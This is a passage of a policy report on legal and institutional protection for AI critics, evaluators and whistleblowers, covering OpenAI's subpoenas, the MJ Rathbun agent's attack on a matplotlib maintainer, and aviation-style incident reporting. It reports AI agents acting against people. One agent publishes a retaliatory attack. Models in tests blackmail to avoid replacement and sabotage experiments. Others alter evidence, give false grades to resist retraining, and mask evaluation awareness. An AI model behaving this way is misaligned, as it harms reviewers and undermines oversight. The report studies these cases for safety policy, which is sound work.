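Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X in October. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said that the brief and Encode's funding, which he said it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with the company's competitors. Kwon added that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin, that sheriffs' deputies routinely deliver such papers, and that the company had not opposed SB 53 but had only suggested ways to align it with other standards (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). He said the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing.

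OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk owned a competing AI company, had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, and had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The public has good reason to want to know if a competitor is secretly paying for a campaign that looks independent. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to learn who funded the groups and whether their backers held equity in competitors (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

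These reasons justify asking about Musk's money much better than they justify the other requests. Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question, and that his organisation's tax filing showed it had received less than $75,000 in the previous year. Encode's private discussions of SB 53 had little to do with Musk's allegation that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he found it hard to see how even proof that Musk had funded the groups would be relevant to the lawsuit.

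Kwon published the text of Calvin's subpoena to show how limited it was. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary highly critical of the company, says the text confirmed the request about SB 53. It says subpoenas are routine in litigation but that these were unusually broad. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected publicly, writing that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk.

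It is hard to prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, and an aggressive law firm could have drafted the requests without thinking about their effect on small charities. But Kwon defended the requests after the recipients had complained, so the company cannot blame only its lawyers.

### What the subpoenas cost and how the case ended

Encode had three full-time employees. Lawyers represented it for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A hypothetical legal bill of $30,000 would have been at least 40% of The Midas Project's annual income, but a negligible share of OpenAI's.

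The subpoenas did not silence Encode or The Midas Project, and both groups drew far more attention once they spoke publicly. Calvin waited to speak until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he did not want a dispute with OpenAI to distract from the bill. If the subpoenas did discourage anyone, it was more likely groups that received none and decided to avoid the subject, but nobody has measured that effect.

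The court was also uneasy about how much information OpenAI was requesting. In August 2025 a judge said she was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow some of the requests, after seeing how widely the company was using that decision. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, further requests about Musk's bid and any involvement by Meta. Neither step was a ruling on whether the subpoenas to the non-profits were lawful.

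Encode told OpenAI that it had no funding from Musk and would not hand over any documents. By 10 October, Encode had heard nothing more. Johnston had also avoided handing over everything the company wanted. The outcomes of the other subpoenas are not public.

On 18 May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit structure. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that the jury needed to answer only two of the eight questions on its form. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the verdict does not show whether Musk had worked with any of the non-profits. Musk said he would appeal (University of Western Australia's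 *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

### Why anti-SLAPP laws may not stop a subpoena

Most American states have laws against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. These are weak lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues by making them pay for a defence. California's anti-SLAPP law works in these steps:

1. The person sued asks the court to strike out the claim early and shows that it arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue.
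2. The party that sued must then show that its claim has a reasonable chance of success. Requests for evidence normally stop while the court decides.
3. If it cannot show this, the court dismisses the claim and normally orders it to pay the other side's legal fees.

If OpenAI had sued The Midas Project for defamation over The OpenAI Files, Johnston could have used this procedure. A red-teamer could use it too if a developer sued her over a critical article. It might not help her if the developer sued over the tests themselves, because the developer could argue that its claim arose from a breach of contract rather than from speech.

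A subpoena to someone outside a lawsuit contains no claim against them, so an anti-SLAPP motion would have nothing to strike out. OpenAI had not sued Encode or The Midas Project. Musk's case was also in federal court, where appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply.

The recipients had to rely on the ordinary rules for federal subpoenas. A recipient can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and then doesn't have to hand over the documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order it. Encode refused, so OpenAI had to decide whether to defend its requests in court. A recipient can also ask a judge to cancel, or "quash", a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. If the company that issued the subpoena didn't take reasonable steps to avoid that burden, the judge can make it pay legal fees, but the recipient usually has to find a lawyer first.

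The US First Amendment gives campaign groups some further protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force a civil rights organisation to reveal its members' names. In 2010, the federal appeals court covering California extended similar protection to a political campaign's internal messages. Encode could have used these rulings to protect its internal discussions of SB 53, but its emails to legislators and journalists would have been harder to protect.

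A court could require a company to get a judge's approval before it subpoenas non-profits that have criticised it, as a reader of *OpenAI #15* suggested. In OpenAI's case, the judge could have limited the subpoena to a question about Musk's funding before anyone had to hire a lawyer. Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the recipients' legal fees. If courts required companies to pay these fees as a condition of approval, companies would have less reason to ask for documents they did not need.

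## AI agents that attack or threaten the people who check them

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh because he had rejected its code. Nobody knew who was running the agent, so he was in a weaker position than the critics OpenAI had subpoenaed, who knew who was pressuring them and could ask a judge for help.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. AI tools had brought them a surge of poor proposals, so matplotlib required that a human be able to show they understood each piece of new code. Shambaugh described what happened next in a series of posts on The Shamblog.

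An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. It was responding to a task that the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Matplotlib sets such tasks aside for new programmers to learn on. Shambaugh, who had spent longer writing up this task than it would have taken him to do it, closed the proposal.

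The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and invented some details. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including that a contributor's history could be used as a weapon. It later apologised, but it left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects.

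The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, whoever had written it. But Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with fake quotations from him. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them.

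### How much the agent did alone

The operator who had set up the agent came forward anonymously after six days. In a statement quoted on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own replies. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, and one told the agent to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but given the rest of the text, the operator probably meant "did not".

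The agent's personality came from a text file that it could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. It prohibited being offensive or leaking private information, and allowed everything else. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to defeat a model's safeguards. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added, so the agent may have written them.

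Shambaugh put odds on three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone | 75% | It was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could | The operator's account is impossible to verify |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent at any time, waited six days and gave only a half-hearted apology | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
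| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | People often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents | The agent's posts read like AI writing, unlike the operator's statement |

The 59 hours of activity show that nobody steered the agent the whole time, but they are weaker evidence that it carried out the attack on its own. The attack took only an hour or two of that period, as Shambaugh told Weiss (2026) in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, and a person could have stepped in for that long. The operator's messages to the agent would show whether someone did, but only the operator's own selection of them is public.

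### The blackmail tests of 2025

Eight months before the attack on Shambaugh, Anthropic had published tests in which agents threatened people at a fictional company. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes the best-known one:

1. The researchers gave a model access to the company's internal emails.
2. The model learned from them that the company was about to replace it.
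3. It also learned that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair.
4. The scenario left the model two real options, which were to accept its replacement or to threaten to reveal the affair.

In Anthropic's tests of 16 models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some of the others did so less often. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models took actions, such as cancelling an emergency alert, that led to an executive's death.

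One objection is that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic conceded that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real situations usually offer other options. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, but one of them later studied his recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the chimp. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, don't dismiss the danger, but they want proper control conditions, a clearer theory of what the tests measure and less language that implies the models have minds.

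Anthropic replies that companies are starting to give agents goals and broad access to personal information, so it is worth knowing what the agents do when something blocks those goals. The attack on Shambaugh partly supports this reply, because nobody had designed the situation as a test and the agent could have moved on to another project. But the agent shamed him publicly rather than blackmailing him, and a person may have been directing it.

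According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test. The company credits training that teaches models the reasons for good behaviour. In one experiment, training on examples of a model behaving well cut the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which the model also reasoned about values and ethics cut it to 3%.

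Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. According to a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Haiku 4.5 at its release because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed this awareness inside the model. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested is less informative. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), GPT 5.2 said in seven of ten runs that it was in a test, but the researchers found that their question had given models a clue.

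Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in simulations with 14 models from six developers. Several of their findings matter to people who check AI systems or report on companies:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other models never did so.
- Several models altered records that could have been evidence of a founder's fraud. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
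- Claude Mythos Preview gave false grades to another model's behaviour in 86% of cases when an accurate grade would have helped to train away a refusal on ethical grounds. The figure fell to 17% when the consequences were reversed.
- Claude Opus 4.5 could not send evidence of a misleading safety claim outside the company, so it gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question to safety researchers at other organisations. She would have suffered any retaliation.

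These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. But the results show that a model that does well on the blackmail test may still undermine the people in charge in other ways.

### An agent, a person with agents, or an employer

If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh without orders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 also acted without orders, though they did not single out a person. Threatening to punish an agent is pointless, so the people who build agents and decide what they may do unsupervised have to prevent such attacks.

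Harassment by people using agents is a more familiar problem, but on a larger scale. Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people, whereas a harasser could previously ruin only a few lives at a time. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. Someone with 90 agents who disliked an evaluator's report could make one person's grudge look like a public outcry. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member.

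An employer can also use AI to find out who reported or leaked something. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' messages. The system then suggests who the source might be. The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The company may have a legitimate reason to look for someone who leaked a trade secret, but the same search could expose an employee who warned the public of a danger.

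### Identifying anonymous writers

A model may also recognise a writer's style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on 15,000 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55% of the reviews. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported at least 25% confidence in a name, it was right 87% of the time.

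These results depend heavily on how much a person has published. Claude Opus 5.5 identified under 2% of texts by people it reported no knowledge of. Many AI safety researchers publish papers and post online, so an anonymous complaint in their own words risks identifying them. A junior engineer with no public writing is much harder to recognise, but her employer can compare the complaint with her emails and chat messages.

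Details in a text can identify people too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with internet access could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The agents named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4. The users had all linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed those links for the test, so the results probably overstate the risk to people who try to hide. The researchers estimate that the agents also correctly identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, but they could not fully verify those matches.

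The agents' mistakes are also dangerous. One in ten of the names they gave for Hacker News users was wrong, so an employer who trusted such a tool could punish somebody who had reported nothing. Anonymous writers cannot do much to protect themselves. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with an AI model helps only partly, and that deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

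### Who could be liable for an attack

Retaliation law applies most clearly to the employer. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies no matter how a company identifies an employee, and it covers employers who act because they believe she made a report. An employee whom a tool wrongly named as the source of a report could therefore have a claim. Regulators can also punish attempts to identify a whistleblower. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague.

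The same law would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun was not his employer and Shambaugh had reviewed code rather than reported a breach of law. An agent has no money and no intent that a court would recognise, so a victim must sue a person or a company. The table shows the likely legal position in the United States.

| Defendant | Defamation | Harassment | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
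| Operator | Possible, if a false statement of fact did damage and the operator was at fault | Weak after one post, stronger if the operator let attacks continue | Unlikely, because the operator sold nothing |
| Developer of the model or agent software | Largely untested, and fault is hard to prove for a post the developer never saw | Very unlikely without an aim to harass | Possible for a faulty design, but damage to reputation alone seldom counts |
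| Platform that hosts the post | Federal law normally protects it from claims over what its users publish | Normally protected | Normally protected |

Shambaugh told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous, although defamation looks like the most natural claim against the operator. Calling somebody insecure or prejudiced is mostly opinion, which American law protects. If the agent had instead falsely claimed that Shambaugh took bribes from a competing project, he could argue that the operator was careless to tell a combative agent to answer people without asking, and to leave it running for six days after the attack.

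If a court considered Shambaugh a public figure in the dispute, he would also have to prove that the operator knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. That is hard to prove against someone who never read the post, so an inattentive operator could be safer from a lawsuit than a careful one. Since January 2026, defendants in California may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the victim must still prove everything else.

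Harassment laws usually require repeated conduct and an intent to harass or frighten. Laws against intimidating witnesses also require intent. A person who directs a hundred agents to harass an evaluator meets both conditions, but an operator who ignored what a single agent was doing probably does not.

A claim against a developer would be hard even to start, because MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies. There is also little precedent. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes. Readers of an agent's blog may see no such warning. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, but they do not cover damage to reputation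 alone and they exempt free software supplied outside a business.

All these claims depend on finding the operator. Shambaugh said he would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then subpoena the email provider. American courts often require some proof of a valid claim before they let anyone unmask an anonymous writer. This requirement slows down victims, but it also protects former employees who criticise AI companies anonymously.

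### Protections in use and proposals

Matplotlib already required a human to vouch for new code. This rule gave Shambaugh a clear reason to refuse the agent's submission, but it could not prevent the attack, which began because he enforced it. The rule also works only if maintainers can recognise agents. Shambaugh told Weiss he had been lucky because this one openly identified itself as an agent.

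GitHub's terms make a human responsible for each automated account and require a valid email address, but other users cannot see who that human is. Moltbook required only an unverified account on X, and OpenClaw required no identifying information.

Traceable identities for agents would fill this gap, but they are still mostly a proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends ways to trace an agent's identity and actions across systems and over time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* raises the harder problem of how a website can verify that a person is accountable for an agent when other agents have passed the task along. NIST, the American standards agency, is examining the question.

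Someone who runs free software at home could ignore a register, though large platforms could refuse unregistered agents. Some operators would then disguise their agents as people. Platforms should keep operators' names confidential unless a court orders them disclosed, or critics who use agents to publish would lose their anonymity.

A simpler idea is to require operators to be reachable. A platform could forward complaints to the operator and suspend the agent if the operator doesn't answer within a day. Shambaugh had publicly asked the operator to contact him, so this rule might have saved him most of the six-day wait. But the operator already knew about the criticism and left the agent running, so the rule would also need to require operators to stop the agent while a complaint is open.

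Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This would help a reviewer if an agent published a fake sexual image of them, but not if it called them a bigot. Extending the rule to written attacks would be risky, because a company could get a critic's accurate post removed by claiming that an agent wrote it. It would be safer to pause the agent's account and leave the disputed text online with a notice until someone reviews it.

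Many scientific journals and conferences withhold reviewers' names from authors. A software project could similarly send rejections from a shared account. MJ Rathbun would then have had no name to search for. However, contributors would find it harder to spot a biased reviewer, so the project would need to keep the reviewer's name on file and hear appeals. The ICML results show that a detailed review can still reveal who wrote it. A short standard rejection would reveal much less about the writer, but a new programmer would also learn less from it.

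Sharing a decision among several people makes it harder to change through threats, but does less to protect the people themselves. If three maintainers must agree to accept an agent's code, frightening one of them into agreeing isn't enough to get it accepted. The agent could still attack all three, since writing two more posts takes almost no effort, but each maintainer would have colleagues who could confirm the reasons for the rejection. The main drawback is that shared decisions take more of volunteers' time, which AI-written proposals already strain. A project could limit this by asking for a second and third opinion only when a contributor disputes a rejection.

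## Guarding witnesses and hiding the names of incident reporters

For 50 years, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA while staying anonymous to the authority that could punish them. A software project that keeps its reviewers' names private uses the same method on a small scale. Criminal courts can seldom hide a witness's name, because the defendant has a right to know who the accuser is. The government therefore gives a few witnesses in serious danger a new name and a new home.

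### Admission to witness protection

The US Witness Security Program has protected more than 19,250 witnesses and family members since it began in 1971, according to *Witness Security*, a page by the U.S. Marshals Service, which guards them. The total was already about 18,600 in September 2017, based on figures in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Handling of Known or Suspected Terrorists* (2017), and more than half of those people were relatives or associates of witnesses. The program therefore seems to have admitted fewer than 100 people a year since 2017.

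The Department of Justice's *Witness Security*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, describes how a witness gets in:

1. A prosecutor applies and shows that the witness is essential to a case involving organised crime, drug trafficking or another serious offence. Some civil and administrative cases also qualify if testifying puts the witness in danger.
2. The witness testifies before a grand jury or commits in some other way to testifying at trial.
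3. The investigating agency describes the threat, and the prosecutor explains why other kinds of protection would not work.
4. The Marshals Service interviews the witness and explains what the program can and cannot provide.
5. The witness and every adult in the household undergo psychological evaluation. The department also considers whether they would endanger their new neighbours, since some witnesses are criminals themselves.
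6. The witness settles any court-ordered debts, or arranges to, and supplies child custody and immigration papers.
7. The department's Office of Enforcement Operations makes the decision.

Agents and prosecutors may not promise anyone a place in the witness protection program. If a witness is in immediate danger, the Marshals can protect them temporarily after the interview, before the rest of the assessment is complete.

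Witnesses usually receive new identities, medical care and money for basic living costs. The Marshals help them find housing and "one reasonable job opportunity", according to the Department of Justice's *Witness Services*. The department's *Subsistence Guidelines* exclude people who can support themselves from the living allowance. The Marshals Service states that nobody who followed the program's rules has ever been harmed or killed, but this record leaves out people who broke the rules, for example by going home.

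Witness protection is hard on families. The Department of Justice's *Procedures for Securing Witness Protection*, an archived part of an older manual, covers cases where a protected witness's child has another parent who stays behind. If that parent has visiting rights, they must normally consent to the child's move and change of name, and can then expect about one visit a month. A parent who refuses can seek custody in a state court, and if that parent wins, the child cannot stay in the program.

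Witness protection would rarely suit someone who reports on AI. An evaluator who receives death threats from strangers is not an essential witness in a prosecution, so a prosecutor could not apply for her protection unless somebody was charged. She would also lose more than most witnesses by changing her name, because she relies on her publications and reputation to get work. If she found another job in AI safety, former colleagues would soon recognise her. Beri and Baker's recommendation of witness protection for threatened whistleblowers therefore makes sense only in extreme cases, such as testimony against a violent chip-smuggling ring.

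### Lighter protection from courts

Courts have less drastic measures. Under section 1514 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a federal judge must issue a temporary order against harassing a witness in a federal criminal case if there are reasonable grounds to believe that harassment is happening or that the order is needed to prevent intimidation or retaliation. Only a government lawyer can apply for this order, so it would not help an employee suing her company. She could instead ask the judge in her own case for a protective order, which might keep her address and medical records out of public files.

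Judges in criminal cases can also delay or restrict what the defence learns about a witness before trial. Hiding the witness's name during the trial is much harder, because the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a drug conviction because the trial judge had not let the defence ask the main witness for his real name and address. Courts have made exceptions, as in 2011, when a federal appeals court upheld convictions for funding the Palestinian group Hamas even though two Israeli officials had testified under pseudonyms.

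A pseudonym protects a witness from people who do not already know her. It would have kept the public from learning Devin Kim's name when he sued xAI, but his managers would have recognised the story from the first page of his complaint. For an AI employee, a pseudonym is most useful against online harassment and future employers who search for her name.

### The federal crime of punishing an informant

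Two sections of federal criminal law make it a crime to threaten or punish informants. Section 1512 of Title 18 covers attempts to stop someone from testifying or from telling federal law enforcement about a crime. Threats and intimidation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and harassment up to three. Section 1513 covers retaliation after the person has spoken. An executive who told an engineer that she would never work in AI again if she called the FBI could break section 1512. If she called anyway and the executive fired her for it, section 1513 would apply.

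Most of section 1513 concerns killing, injury and damage to property. Subsection (e), which Congress added in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, punishes anyone who knowingly, and with intent to retaliate, harms a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about an actual or possible federal offence. The harm can include "interference with the lawful employment or livelihood of any person", and the maximum sentence is ten years. A commentary in Law Journal Newsletters (2003) called the provision unprecedented and sweeping, and listed maximum fines of $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company.

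The subsection applies to anyone who retaliates, whether or not they employ the informant. Suppose an evaluator's employee tells the FBI that a developer is shipping chips to a banned buyer, and the developer's chief executive gets her fired by threatening to cancel the evaluator's contract. Most states' whistleblower laws would give her no claim against the developer, but the chief executive could go to prison under the subsection.

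Prosecutors seldom use it. *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, from TRAC, a Syracuse University research centre that tracks federal enforcement, counts 16 prosecutions and 12 convictions under section 1513 in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. Those figures cover the whole section, including violent attacks, so the number of cases about lost jobs must be smaller.

One explanation is that prosecutors can use other laws. *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Provisions*, a legal commentary, questioned the subsection's value because it arguably only extended existing offences such as witness tampering. This slightly underrates the subsection, since tampering is about preventing a report, while a company may take revenge long after the FBI has received one. A better explanation is that intent is hard to prove. Prosecutors would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that an executive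 acted out of revenge, when the personnel file gives poor performance as the reason. An employee suing under California's contributing-factor test has a far easier task.

Most AI reports would also fail one of the subsection's other conditions:

- **The information must concern a federal offence.** A dangerous model that breaks no law does not qualify, and neither does a breach of SB 53, which is a state law with civil penalties.
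- **The recipient must be a law enforcement officer.** Federal law defines this as someone who works for or on behalf of the federal government and has authority to prevent, investigate or prosecute offences. A journalist, a private evaluator or California's attorney general would not normally count.
- **The information must be true.** Most whistleblower laws protect an honest and reasonable mistake, but this one does not.

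Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his memo to OpenAI's board, Kim warned his managers and legal department, and Tomek Korbak talked to METR. None of these disclosures went to a federal officer, so subsection (e) would not have applied even with proof of deliberate revenge.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

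The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but it attracted little support. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) attributes this partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose contributors believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. Pilots also had reason to be cautious because the FAA could suspend their licences. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the airline pilots' union told the agency "you cannot be the recipient of the information".

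The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA studied human error and could not punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA ran it, and the FAA paid for most of it. The representatives of pilots, controllers and airlines who advised on its design then recommended it to their members, which probably mattered as much as the formal rules.

NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* also explains why a system inside one company is not enough. Staff may hold back details that could make the company liable, and managers may suppress facts that would help a competitor. The lessons usually stay inside the company, as they did at United in 1974. The anonymous channels that SB 53 requires inside large AI developers have the same weaknesses, since no developer has to warn the others about what its staff report.

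### What happens to a report

The NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the process. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, would go through these steps:

1. She fills in a form online or on paper. Her name and contact details go on a separate strip at the top.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days.
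3. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the accident investigators. Her name stays on the report in both cases.
4. If it reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem.
5. An analyst may telephone her to clarify what happened. Reports from other people about the same event go into a single record.
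6. NASA returns the strip to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes other details that could identify her or anyone else in the report.
7. The report may then enter a public database. NASA destroys the original.

The strip is the only proof that the reporter filed a report, and nobody else has it. Once NASA has finished with the report, neither a court order nor a burglary at the agency would reveal her name. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

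The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000, for a total of over 2.3 million (NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026)). According to the FAA, fewer than 20% enter the public database. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake the marked pavement for a taxiway.

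Nobody can count the accidents this reporting system has prevented. The reports are also a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, claimed that the agency already knew about most of the problems the system identified. The advisory committee disagreed and judged the reports frank and useful, especially on human error. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, because the committee's members represented the people the system protected and the system was limiting the FAA's power to punish.

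### The ten-day rule and the waiver of penalties

Anonymity alone would not help a pilot whose mistake an air traffic controller had seen, because the FAA would learn of it anyway. The system therefore offers a second protection. The FAA may still record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
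- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence against her, except where it concerns a crime or an accident.

At first, a single report extended the waiver to everyone involved in the event. Bond wanted to abolish this. He said that over two years it had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots, compared with 324 that the FAA completed. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA had not checked with NASA in time. The two sides compromised, and since 1979 only the person who reports has received the waiver.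 That person must also prove that they reported, which the returned strip makes easy.

This history is useful for AI because it shows where such a promise can go wrong. If everybody gets a waiver, a careless colleague benefits from somebody else's honesty, but limiting it to the reporter can set colleagues against one another. The ten-day limit rewards people for reporting promptly instead of waiting to see whether anyone noticed. The waiver excludes deliberate acts, so nobody can use a report to excuse sabotage.

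The system depends on funding from the regulator it keeps at a distance. In June 2025 the government asked for comments on how well the system worked, and some people feared cuts. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that officials called the request a routine review.

### AI incident reports in California

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition covers harm that has already happened, such as an injury caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

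A developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The rule on deception is the only part of California's reporting duty that covers near misses, which make up most of what pilots report to NASA. A law that required an injury would not have covered the United crew's narrow escape in 1974. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so California's duty to report would have applied only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

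Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which says they can do so confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The law gives these reporters much less confidentiality than NASA gives pilots. Like employees' reports, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. But the office and the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and the law does not require them to consider the reporter's identity first. The law gives more protection to companies' secrets than to reporters' names, since reports that reach legislators may lack details that companies call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) points out.

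| | Aviation (ASRS) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, voluntarily | Frontier developers must, and the public may |
| What they report | Errors, hazards and near misses | Mostly incidents that have already caused serious harm |
| Time limit | 10 days to qualify for the waiver | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Recipient | A research agency with no power to punish | An emergency office that may pass reports to other agencies |
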